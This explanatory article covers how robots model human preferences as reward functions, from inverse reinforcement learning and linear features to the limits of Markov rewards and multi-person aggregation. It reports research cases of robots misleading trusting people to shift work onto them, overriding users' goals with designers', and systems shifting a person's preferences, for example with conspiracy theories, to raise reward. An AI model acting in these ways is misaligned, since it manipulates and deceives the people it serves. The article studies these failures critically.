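# Modelling human preferences as reward functions for robot planning

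## Telling a robot what a person wants

A robot that works near people needs a description of what they want from it, in a form that a planning program can use. Roboticists usually write this description as a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of situation, robot action and human action. Higher numbers go to combinations the person would like better. The planning program then searches for the motion with the highest total reward. The method comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. Researchers have applied it to robot arms that hand objects to people, mobile robots in homes and shops, and cars that share the road with human drivers.

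Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee across a kitchen table where someone is sitting, and the fastest path takes the mug close to that person's face. That path is the best one if the robot considers only the instruction to move the mug to the other side, but the person would hate it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) built their mathematics in *Physical Interaction as Communication* on nearly the same scene, with an arm that brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet while a person sits nearby. It is still a standard example. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who teaches an arm to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close it gets to the human.

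### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the world, the robot and the person that matters for what happens next. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) divides it into those three parts. At the kitchen table, it covers where the mug is and how full it is, the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and where the person's head is and which way it is moving. If the state leaves out how full the mug is, a reward built on that state must score a full mug and an empty one the same if all else is equal, even though people care about the difference. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a laptop on the table, where a full mug close to the laptop is much more dangerous than an empty one.

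An *action* is what one party does at one moment. Losey and colleagues define the robot's action as the torques (turning forces) that its motors apply at the joints, and the person's action as the torques added by pushing on the arm. The arm moves according to the sum of the two. A person can also act without touching the arm, by leaning back or reaching for the sugar.

String the states and actions together over time and the result is a *trajectory*: the whole carry, from the moment the gripper lifts the mug to the moment it lets go. The *reward function* r scores each moment of it. Write s for the state, a for the robot's action and h for the person's action, with a subscript t for the time step. The *return* R is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

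R = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, T

Here T is the *horizon*, the last moment that the planner considers. Engineers often use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

Designers commonly define r as a weighted sum of measurable quantities, such as the distance to the person. Suppose r subtracts a penalty for every moment the mug is near the person's face. A planner can then raise the return by keeping the mug farther away or by moving it past the face faster. Most people would find a fast-moving mug of hot coffee worse than a slow one, but r doesn't account for this unless the designer also includes speed.

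A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. If the person leans forward halfway through the carry, a robot following a policy takes the action given for the new state, while a robot following a stored trajectory continues the planned motion.

*Planning over a horizon* means searching for the robot actions from now until T that bring the highest return. Because r depends on h, the planner needs to predict what the person will do. Dragan describes robots that carry out only the first action of a plan, observe what has changed and plan again, so they can revise the plan if the prediction was wrong. If the horizon is too short, the arm can move into a corner where every way out passes the person's face.

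### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Finding the behaviour that a given reward calls for is the *forward problem*. It can take a lot of computing, but it is clearly posed, and the answer can be checked by measuring what the robot does. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) reports such a check on a real robot. Preferences stated in ordinary language set how much weight the navigation program gave to distance from people, distance from objects, or efficiency, and a motion-capture system tracked the result. In every environment, the robot's average distance from people was largest when the setting for people was turned up. In the home, the efficiency setting produced the shortest route, and in a supermarket the setting for objects kept the robot farther from fragile goods than the baseline did. These measurements establish that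 the behaviour followed the settings, but not whether the settings captured what the people nearby wanted.

The *inverse problem* is to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) defines it formally as inferring a reward function R from a policy π that was derived from R. The same article relates this to revealed preference in economics, which infers what people value from what they choose. Work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single choices, though, whereas carrying a mug involves a long series of choices, each of which changes the options for the next.

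Suppose the person at the table carries the mug past a friend, keeping it low and well out to the side. Several reward functions would make that the best path. One might penalise nearness to faces, and another the risk of staining clothes. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, because all paths would then tie for best. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, so the person's actual reward function can't be identified from the behaviour alone.

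Lecture notes from Stanford present two general approaches to learning from an expert: copying the expert's motion and inferring the reward behind it. Copying is simpler and has its uses, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. If the person's chair moves, the copied path may run through the place where their head now is, whereas a planner with a reward that penalises nearness to faces will find a new path. This advantage depends on having inferred the right reward from the many that fitted. If the robot had instead inferred a reward for keeping to the left side of the table, it would carry that over too.

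It can be hard to write a reward function by hand for a task with several aims, because the designer must specify exactly how to trade them off. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving in their paper *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many people who drive well could not say how much following distance they would give up to save a minute.

### From control laws to people with aims

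Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem for machines, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, such as an autopilot's rule for turning measurements into rudder movements, and a performance index is the overall score that the law maximises or minimises. Kalman gave a complete answer only for linear systems that do not change over time, with a single control variable, every state variable measurable, and a quadratic score, meaning one made of squares and products. In these systems, a stable control law is optimal under some index exactly when its feedback does not amplify the effect of variations in the system's components at any frequency.

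Soon afterwards, Obermayer and Muckler (1965), two engineers working under a NASA contract, applied the same question to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*. They took published mathematical models of people doing tracking tasks, in which an operator works a control to keep a displayed error small, and used a computer to find the weights that would make each operator's behaviour optimal. Some of the weights were negative, which would mean that the operator preferred error.

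Obermayer and Muckler did not take that at face value. Their method allowed only quadratic scores and ignored the operator's reaction delay, and they thought it possible that the operators were responding to information that the models left out. They had little data, generally from one subject per condition, and called the results inconclusive. A wrong model of how a person acts still leads to a strange account of what the person wants. Obermayer and Muckler were also dissatisfied with writing the score by hand. They reported that designers tried one performance index after another until something looked good. The engineer had to define "optimal" mathematically, "an obligation he can only imperfectly fulfill".

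Russell introduced the question to machine learning in 1998 as *inverse reinforcement learning*. The task was to determine the reward an agent is maximising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he already had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Two years later, Ng and Russell presented three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic case of an observer who has seen only some trajectories. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so they preferred one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the person's own.

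In all this work, the person is a demonstrator whom the learner only observes. The robots that moved among people came from a different line of research, which modelled people more crudely. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) traces that line to two robot tour guides of the 1990s, RHINO in Bonn and MINERVA at the Smithsonian in Washington. Nearly every such system before 2010 first predicted where people would go and then planned a path around them.

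That order causes problems in crowds. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. The mug arm can freeze in the same way. If the forecast allows the person's head to be anywhere within leaning distance, no path across the table is safe, and the arm stops. Better forecasts of each person separately would miss the way people make room, so the paper proposes that the robot anticipate this cooperation.

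Dragan pointed out in 2017 that people react to what a robot does, so they are more than moving obstacles. Her formulation gives the human and the robot each a reward function, which may be the same or different. Each function depends on what both parties do, and neither party necessarily knows the other's. A robot arm that plans this way can start to move the mug, expecting the person to lean back a little to avoid spilled coffee. Whether it should rely on that depends on what the person wants from the robot. Dragan argues that a robot meant to help someone should not take its own reward as given, since what it ought to maximise is in that person's head.

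### Why physical tasks are different

A person can read a chatbot's draft of a letter and throw it away, but they have to correct a robot carrying a mug while it is moving. If the mug comes too close, they will push the arm away, and the controller has to interpret the push. Losey and colleagues explain that controllers have traditionally treated it as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves roughly like a spring attached to its planned path. It gives way while the person pushes, and once they let go it returns to the path past their face.

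Losey and colleagues instead propose treating the push as evidence about the person's reward, since someone who pushes the robot's arm probably thinks it is doing the task wrong. This seems right for the mug, though, as they note, pushes are imprecise. Someone pushing the mug away from a face may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that treated every part of the push as intentional would learn that the person likes tilted mugs.

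Contact with a robot can also hurt, and how close is too close depends on what the robot is holding. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues designed one of their simulated tasks around this, with an arm that carries a utensil of varying sharpness. They give keeping sharper objects farther from the human and pointed away as an example of a sensible preference. Hot coffee calls for similar care. The danger also limits how a robot can learn. Reinforcement learning ordinarily improves by trying actions and seeing what reward they bring, but trying a bad path near a person means swinging hot coffee past their face.

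People leave much of what they want from a physical task unsaid. "Bring the mug over" doesn't specify how high, how fast or at what tilt to carry the mug, or how far to keep it from the person's face. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, lists 37 preferences, including slowing down, avoiding sudden acceleration, keeping away from the stove, moving higher and picking things up by the handle. Many of these concern only how the task is done, which instructions tend to leave out, and don't change its goal. Preferences also differ between people, and Losey and colleagues add that the same person's objective can change from one day to the next.

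Asking people to teach the robot doesn't fully solve this. Merker and colleagues point out that human working memory is limited, so someone showing a robot how to do a task will attend to some aspects and neglect others. In their coffee example, the teaching makes clear what the user wants regarding the laptop, but not regarding the robot's distance from the human. This omission is troubling, since nothing suggests that the user cares less about people than about laptops.

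A robot can infer some unspoken preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a robot that treats the room it starts in as the result of a person having acted on an unknown reward for some time. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone wants apples picked, because apples don't get into baskets on their own. By similar reasoning, the robot can infer that it should not break a vase. The mug arm could also infer a preference from a laptop that someone has pushed to the far end of the table, away from the cups. But a room reflects only the preferences its owner has had occasion to act on, and few people have yet had to arrange a kitchen around a robot arm that moves coffee past their faces.

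## Writing a person's objective as a reward function

Roboticists who want to write down a person's objective usually start from the formulation that Dragan set out in 2017, with one reward for the robot and another for the person. Papers in this field mostly write x for the state, u_R for the robot's action and u_H for the person's, in place of the s, a and h used so far. In this notation, the three parts of the state are:

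x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)

The two rewards are:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person

Everything before the semicolon changes from moment to moment. The *parameters* θ after it stay fixed during a task but can differ between agents. For the person at the kitchen table, θ_H would include how much they mind hot coffee near their face. Each agent's return is its own reward summed over the horizon:

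R_R = Σₜ r_R(xₜ, u_R,ₜ, u_H,ₜ; θ_R)

R_H = Σₜ r_H(xₜ, u_R,ₜ, u_H,ₜ; θ_H)

Both sums run over the same trajectory, but the two agents may rank trajectories differently.

### Why each reward depends on both agents

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table in two rounds. In each round, one of them can bring up to two plates. At the end, both get one point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for the plates it brought in each round. The robot loses 0.2 times the square of that number, and the person loses 0.25 times the square.

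If the robot brings two plates in both rounds, there are four plates on the table. The robot's return is 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person's is 4. If the robot brings one plate and the person then brings two, there are three plates on the table. The robot's return rises to 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8, and the person's falls to 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot's reward has no term for the person's carrying, but that carrying still raises the robot's return because both rewards depend on the number of plates on the table.

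A reward can also depend directly on actions. Losey and Sadigh subtract a huge penalty from both rewards if the two carry at the same time, so the penalty depends on both actions together. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues penalize a person's push on a robot arm that is moving the person's mug. They subtract λ‖u_H‖², the squared size of the push times a constant λ, from the task score. Without that term, a carry that the robot got right by itself would score the same as one where the person had to push the arm along the same path.

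### Whose reward the robot maximises

A designer first chooses whether r_R and r_H should be the same function. In a handover they can be. In the version Dragan describes, both equal the negative of the *ergonomic cost*, a measure of how awkwardly the person has to bend their arm to take the object and put it down. Neither function includes the robot's own effort.

A robot can share a person's reward function without knowing it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes assembly work where the tolerances and completion times are well defined but mechanics do the rest in their own ways. The paper models the mechanic as a leader and the robot as an assistant. The robot's reward is defined to be the mechanic's, and the robot has to find out what that is.

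A single reward shared by all drivers would be a poor model of driving. A robot car pursues its passenger's objective, while the driver in the next lane has a different destination, and sometimes only one of them can take a gap in traffic. Separate rewards need not make the robot selfish. Dragan describes a car at an intersection whose reward was higher if the human driver went first. The planner had the car start backing up, which made it safer for the human to go.

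The reward is harder to choose when the robot is meant to help a person but its designers think it knows better. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this arrangement *equal partners* and give the robot a different reward from the person's. In their example, someone uses a joystick to steer an assistive arm towards the left of two bottles, while the robot's reward favours the right one, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. They compared a robot that always followed the user, one that always pursued its own goal, and one that estimated how willing the user was to adapt and then either led or followed. The robot that always pursued its own goal performed best but lost the user's trust. The one that estimated adaptability performed better than the one that always followed, and users trusted the two about equally.

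The robot that ignored its users was bound to score highest, because the experiment measured performance by the robot's own goal. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people were better off, which depends on why the two rewards differ. A user who hasn't noticed that the heavy bottle should go first would probably welcome the correction. But if the user likes the left bottle and the designer likes the right one, the robot is replacing the user's preference with the designer's.

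Losey and Sadigh show how this can harm the person. In their plate game, a robot that maximises its own reward around someone who trusts it does best with the second outcome, which gives the robot 2.8 and the person 2. The person sees the robot bring a single plate, concludes that carrying is hard for it, and gets up to help. The robot gains 0.4 from this and the person loses 2. A robot that maximised the person's reward would have carried all four plates. Losey and Sadigh suggest that misleading people could be useful when they rely on an assistive robot too much, but then someone else has decided how much carrying is good for them.

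If the robot adopts the person's reward, as Dragan argues a helpful robot should, θ_R equals θ_H and the robot is uncertain about both. This seems right for the mug arm, because with a fixed goal of its own, such as cups delivered per hour, the arm would take the person's discomfort into account only when that discomfort slowed deliveries.

### Features and weights

The second choice is the formula. Most of this work uses the weighted sum described earlier, known as a *linear reward*:

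r = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

Each φ is one of the measurable quantities, called a *feature*, and each θ is the weight on it. Because the weights stay constant along the trajectory, the return is the weighted sum of the features' totals, so for given weights it depends only on those k totals, however long the trajectory is.

Suppose the mug arm has two paths. The short one takes 4 seconds, and the mug is near the person for 2 of them. The detour takes 6 seconds and never goes near. Let the return be minus the total time, minus w times the time spent near the person:

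short path: −4 − 2w

detour: −6

The detour has the higher reward exactly when 2w > 2, or w > 1, and the two paths tie at w = 1. The weight w is the number of extra seconds of carrying that this person would accept to avoid one second of having the coffee beside them.

The number 1 has no meaning without the definition of the second feature. Every row below uses the same paths and the same person.

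| Second feature | Short path | Detour | Detour wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds near the person | 2 | 0 | w > 1 |
| Minutes near the person | 1/30 | 0 | w > 60 |
| Number of times the mug passes the person | 1 | 0 | w > 2 |
| Seconds near, with a wider radius for "near" | 3 | 2 | w > 2 |
| Seconds near, with a radius that covers the whole table | 4 | 6 | never |

Changing from seconds to minutes is harmless if the designer remembers to rescale the weight. But widening the radius would make the arm switch to the short path at w = 1.5, because the detour no longer avoids the penalty. If the radius covers the whole table, the penalty simply grows with the time taken, and no positive weight will make the arm take the detour.

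Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do to keep training stable, can make the choice between two paths depend on which other paths are candidates. If the designer divides each of the mug's totals by the largest value among the candidate paths, the short path scores 4/6 on time and 1 on nearness, the detour scores 1 and 0, and the detour wins when w exceeds 1/3. If the designer then adds a third path that takes 12 seconds and that nobody would choose, all the times are divided by 12 instead of 6, and the detour wins when w exceeds 1/6.

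*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a real feature set for a similar scene, in which a simulated arm carries a coffee cup over a cluttered table. Each point on the arm's path is described by 109 numbers, including the joint angles and the position of every object. The paper reduces these to four features that matter: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the human, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. Horizontal distance ignores height, so a cup directly above the laptop counts as touching it however high it is. This is sensible because coffee spilled from above would fall onto the laptop.

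Uprightness is the cosine of the angle between the gripper's upward axis and the vertical. It equals 1 for a level cup and about 0.94 for one tilted by 20 degrees. If distances are in metres and all the weights are equal, that tilt lowers the reward by about as much as moving 6 centimetres closer to the laptop. A person carrying a full cup would consider the tilt much more important, so equal weights here would not mean equal importance.

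### A driver's reward

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) gives a complete linear reward for a simulated human driver on a three-lane road. The driver chooses an acceleration a and a turning rate ω. The table lists the features as costs, which the driver minimises. In it, p is a car's sideways position, increasing to the left, y is its position along the road, and N is the normal distribution's bell curve.

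| Feature | Cost | Wish behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Car proximity | N((p_R, y_R) given (p_H, y_H), σ²_car) | Don't hit the robot car |
| Lane edges | N(left edge given p, σ²_lane) + N(right edge given p, σ²_lane) | Stay in the middle of the lane |
| Forward progress | −(yₜ₊₁ − yₜ) | Get somewhere |
| Bounded control | exp(a − a_max) + exp(ω − ω_max) | Have a smooth ride within the car's limits |
| Road edge | exp(p − left road edge) + exp(right road edge − p) | Stay on the road |

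The first feature makes the human's reward depend on the robot's position. This feature's penalty is largest when the two cars' centres coincide and shrinks with distance, so the driver's best action depends on where the robot goes. The robot car has a similar set of features, plus a penalty for hitting two trucks that block the centre and right lanes ahead of it. Swamy and colleagues tuned the driver's weights by hand until the driving looked natural.

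The effect of each weight depends on the shape of its formula. In two dimensions, doubling the width σ_car of the bell curve cuts its peak to a quarter, so the same weight gives a wider but much weaker penalty for collisions. For the exponentials, no change of weight can make up for a change of units. Switching p from metres to feet raises the penalty for a car one metre beyond the road edge from about 2.7 to about 27, but lowers it from about 0.6 to about 0.2 for a car half a metre inside the edge.

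People can check a reward like this by reading it. As written, the control term penalises hard acceleration but not hard braking, because exp(a − a_max) is almost zero when a is large and negative. A designer who cared about passengers' comfort could quickly spot this and add a term for braking.

You can't tell from the formula that real drivers care about something else. Swamy and colleagues simulated several drivers who did, while the robot still assumed the original features. One was more comfortable with cars alongside than in its own lane, one disliked having cars in its blind spot, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The robot still did well, but partly by luck. It wrongly expected the aggressive driver to slow down, so it merged in front, which happened to work because its planner looked only a short way ahead. A high score for the robot is therefore weak evidence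 that the features describe the person.

### A cost for comfortable handovers

Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, wrote the ergonomic cost as a weighted squared distance from a comfortable posture:

C(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ (qᵢ − qᵢ*)²

Here qᵢ is the angle of the person's i-th arm joint as they take the object, qᵢ* is that joint's neutral angle, where it is most comfortable, and wᵢ is the weight on deviating from it. Someone with a stiff shoulder would have large weights on the shoulder joints. With seven joints, the model has seven weights and seven neutral angles. Because the deviations are squared, doubling one quadruples its penalty, and changing from radians to degrees multiplies every penalty by about 3,300.

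The neutral angles are part of the features, so changing the weights cannot correct an error in them. If the formula gives the wrong resting position for the elbow, a larger weight on the elbow makes the robot favor that position more strongly.

Bestick and colleagues admit that in earlier work they, like other groups, had "simply written down" a cost function that seemed reasonable. This worried them because the formula might be wrong even for an average person, and people differ in strength, age and injuries. They tried estimating the neutral posture for five people from handovers of bicycle handlebars and a bicycle lock. Handovers chosen to be informative gave four distinct postures among the five people, while handovers chosen for comfort gave only two. People probably do differ, but it is hard to say by how much from five participants and a count that depends on which objects the robot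 offered.

### Rewards learned by neural networks

A linear reward can only use features that someone has thought of and the robot can measure. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards written as programs are flexible and interpretable, but rely on variables that are easy to read in a simulator and often noisy or unavailable in a real room. Many preferences are also conditional. A weighted sum of distance and openness can't express "Keep away from the laptop, but only with an open cup", so the designer has to add a feature for that combination and for each other combination that matters.

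One remedy is to keep the weighted sum but let a neural network learn the features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train a network that reshapes a feature according to the context. When the stove is off, the network maps every distance from the stove to the same value, while the weight still expresses how much the person cares about safety relative to speed. With simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned the context implicitly.

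In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) trained networks on the open-cup case. Their relational model receives quantities that a person has specified, such as each object's distance from the gripper and whether it is open, fragile or hot. Their graph models receive only the positions and corners of the objects and must be trained to infer the relations from these. The graph models were better at learning that a closed cup needs no caution, with almost no error. But in tests where the robot only had to avoid the laptop, they tended to mark too wide an area around it as bad. The relational model, with its hand-specified inputs, gave more consistent results. Ngui and colleagues generated all the training examples themselves, so the models have yet to be tested with examples from ordinary users.

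In both cases the designer still has a named feature and can inspect it by plotting it over the table. Other reward models score a video of the robot against a written instruction, so nobody has to define "folded" for towels or "tidy" for shelves. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods, most of them recent, that aim to replace a separate hand-written reward for each task with an evaluator that works across many. This approach covers a much wider range of tasks, and it may be the only practical option for a general household robot.

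However, it becomes hard to say what the number means. Liang and colleagues found that the output called "reward" can be a success probability, a percentage of completion, a preference score or an expected future return, depending on the model. In the mug example, w = 1 has a definite meaning in seconds, but an output of 0.7 from a reward model might mean that the task is 70 per cent finished or that it will probably succeed, and it might not measure either one accurately. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf, which wipes out all its progress. Of nine reward models, five gave lower scores when the shelf fell, but two ended up giving higher scores than before.

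Researchers have tried to make rewards easier to understand after they have been learned. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) converted learned rewards into simpler but equivalent ones before plotting them, and found that the results were often much easier to understand. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The maps helped narrow down how a reward worked but did not predict the behaviour it would produce. When the score was removed from the screen, one learned reward for the video game Seaquest became much noisier but could still train a player that did better than chance.

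## What a single reward function cannot express

Every reward function described so far gives a number to each moment and adds the numbers up, whether a designer wrote it or a neural network learned it. Some human preferences cannot be expressed this way. Unlike a forgotten feature, this problem can remain even when the designer has thought of everything that matters at each moment.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the opposite view. His *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. The conditions apply to gambles between trajectories as well as to trajectories themselves, since a robot can rarely be sure how a motion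 will turn out.

| Condition | What it requires of the person at the table |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, they prefer one or find the two equally good |
| Transitivity | If they prefer the detour to the short path, and the short path to no coffee, they prefer the detour to no coffee |
| Independence | If they prefer the detour to the short path, they also prefer a coin toss between the detour and no coffee to a coin toss between the short path and no coffee |
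| Continuity | If they rank the detour above the short path and the short path above a scald, some gamble between the detour and a scald is exactly as good as the short path |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two continuations multiplies the strength of their preference between the two by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step |

The first four are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Together they guarantee that some function V gives each trajectory a number, and that the person ranks gambles by their average V. A designer could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises V, but working that out may require the whole history up to that step. The fifth condition removes the need for history:

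V(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · V(h)

Here t is one step and h is everything after it. If γ is 1 at every step, V is the return, the plain sum of rewards. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences meet all five conditions.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in experiments that people's choices often violate the expected utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how they pursue them. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much if the robot has to infer the goals from behaviour alone.

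### Two handovers to the same hand

Suppose a robot hands someone two plates, one after the other, and the person puts the first down before taking the second. The person wants to take both plates with the same hand. If LR means taking the first plate with the left hand and the second with the right, they prefer LL to LR, and RR to RL.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the first and second handover, each depending only on the hand used at that step. Then:

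LL over LR: r₁(L) + r₂(L) > r₁(L) + r₂(R), so r₂(L) > r₂(R)

RR over RL: r₁(R) + r₂(R) > r₁(R) + r₂(L), so r₂(R) > r₂(L)

No numbers satisfy both lines, so no such reward exists. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies r₂ by a factor that is never negative. The preference breaks the fifth condition, since the first step reverses the ranking of what follows.

We can fix this by adding the first hand, m, to the state. Let r₁ always be 0, and let r₂ be 1 if the second hand matches m and 0 otherwise. LL and RR then have a return of 1, and the mixed sequences have a return of 0. The two inequalities no longer conflict because they apply to different states.

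Remembering earlier handovers makes the state larger. With two handovers, the robot has to distinguish two situations at the second step instead of one. With ten, a full record would distinguish 2⁹ = 512 histories before the last handover. This preference needs only four memory values (nothing yet, all left, all right, mixed), but a designer has to know that in advance. A *reward machine*, which pairs a reward with a small memory of this kind, is one standard way to represent such a preference.

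In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such failures occur for several kinds of task. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. They also found an efficient test for whether a given task has a Markov reward in a given environment. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no such reward. Because the sets were random, the results don't show how often people's preferences fail the test. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for a robot that moves between homes.

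### Limits that nothing should outweigh

A person may want the robot arm never to scald them, however much time it would save. Suppose the reward function subtracts one point per second and a million points for a scald. If a detour takes two seconds longer than the short path, the arm will take the short path whenever that adds less than a two-in-a-million chance of a scald. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. If the person really means "never", their preferences violate continuity, because they consider no gamble with any chance of a scald as good as the detour.

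*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) represents such preferences with a reward made of two numbers. The planner compares plans by safety first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. Taken literally, this rule would stop a robot arm from ever carrying a mug, because leaving it in the cabinet is always slightly safer. People who let a robot arm bring them coffee evidently accept some risk, so a large finite penalty probably describes their preferences better than an absolute rule.

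Engineers often set a limit on risk instead and maximise reward within it. This can break independence. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of a spill, the detour scores 1 with no risk, and the short path scores 3 with a 2 per cent risk. The planner chooses the detour because the short path is over the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the arm carries anything, and not carrying scores 0, the short path's overall risk falls to 1 per cent and the planner chooses it, with an expected score of 1.5 against 0.5 for the detour. The person in front of the arm still faces a 2 per cent risk whenever it carries something along the short path. A speed cap near people avoids this problem because it removes actions from the planner's choice, and a single reward can rank the ones that remain.

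Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks where risk matters, or most tasks that depend on what remains possible.

### Preferences that are missing or unfinished

A robot that helps someone dress after a stroke can do everything quickly and comfortably, or it can wait while they struggle with the buttons themselves. The person may be unable to say which is better. If they found the two equally good, making the quick option a minute quicker would settle the choice, but it won't if they can't weigh comfort against independence. A reward function can't represent incomparable options like these, since one return must be higher than the other or the two must be equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, therefore concludes that rewards can encode only goals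 that rule out incomparable options.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews the debate and concludes that it isn't irrational to have such gaps. The usual argument against them is that someone could lead a person with gaps through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, but a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The paper suggests giving options a range of values, or several separate values, so that a system can recognise a hard choice. The dressing robot still has to do something, but it can ask the person. With a single reward, it might settle the question the same way every morning, based on a weight that means nothing to the person.

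Other preferences form during the task. Someone who has never taken a cup from a robot probably has no view about which way the handle should point until the first awkward grasp. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction, so a snapshot can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. In the cup example, the robot can aim for what the person would want after a few tries, because that later view is better informed. This works less well when the later view is different but no better informed.

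### Preferences that the robot changes

A robot can also change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the person's parameters θ change over time, partly in response to what the system does. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the second step cancels the loss from the first, and influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onward.

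Suppose a person wants to keep dressing themselves, but a robot dresses them every day. They are annoyed at first, then lose the skill, and eventually prefer to be dressed. If the robot maximises the sum of each morning's satisfaction, their later satisfaction can outweigh their early annoyance.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences also has problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that scores outcomes by that ambition pushes him into the life and keeps him there. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve these problems either, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, raise the reward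 immediately.

Putting θ into the state worked for the handovers, but it fails here. It lets the planner predict what the person will come to want, but it doesn't settle whether the person's earlier or later self should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In several of their examples, including Bob's, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

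This matters more the longer the robot and the person spend together. Treating θ as fixed is reasonable for two handovers, which will hardly change what anyone wants, but much less reasonable for a robot that dresses someone every morning for years.

### Several people at one table

Now suppose three people share the table, and the arm can take route A, B or C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but a reward that matched the majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) works through a cycle with the same proportions and finds that giving the reward model more detail about the options can't remove the cycle.

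Using strengths of preference avoids the cycle. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person and the planner satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the planner follows any unanimous preference, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utility by ten leaves all their choices unchanged and gives them ten times the influence on the sum, so behaviour alone can't show what the weights should be, and someone has to decide how one person's fright compares with another's delay.

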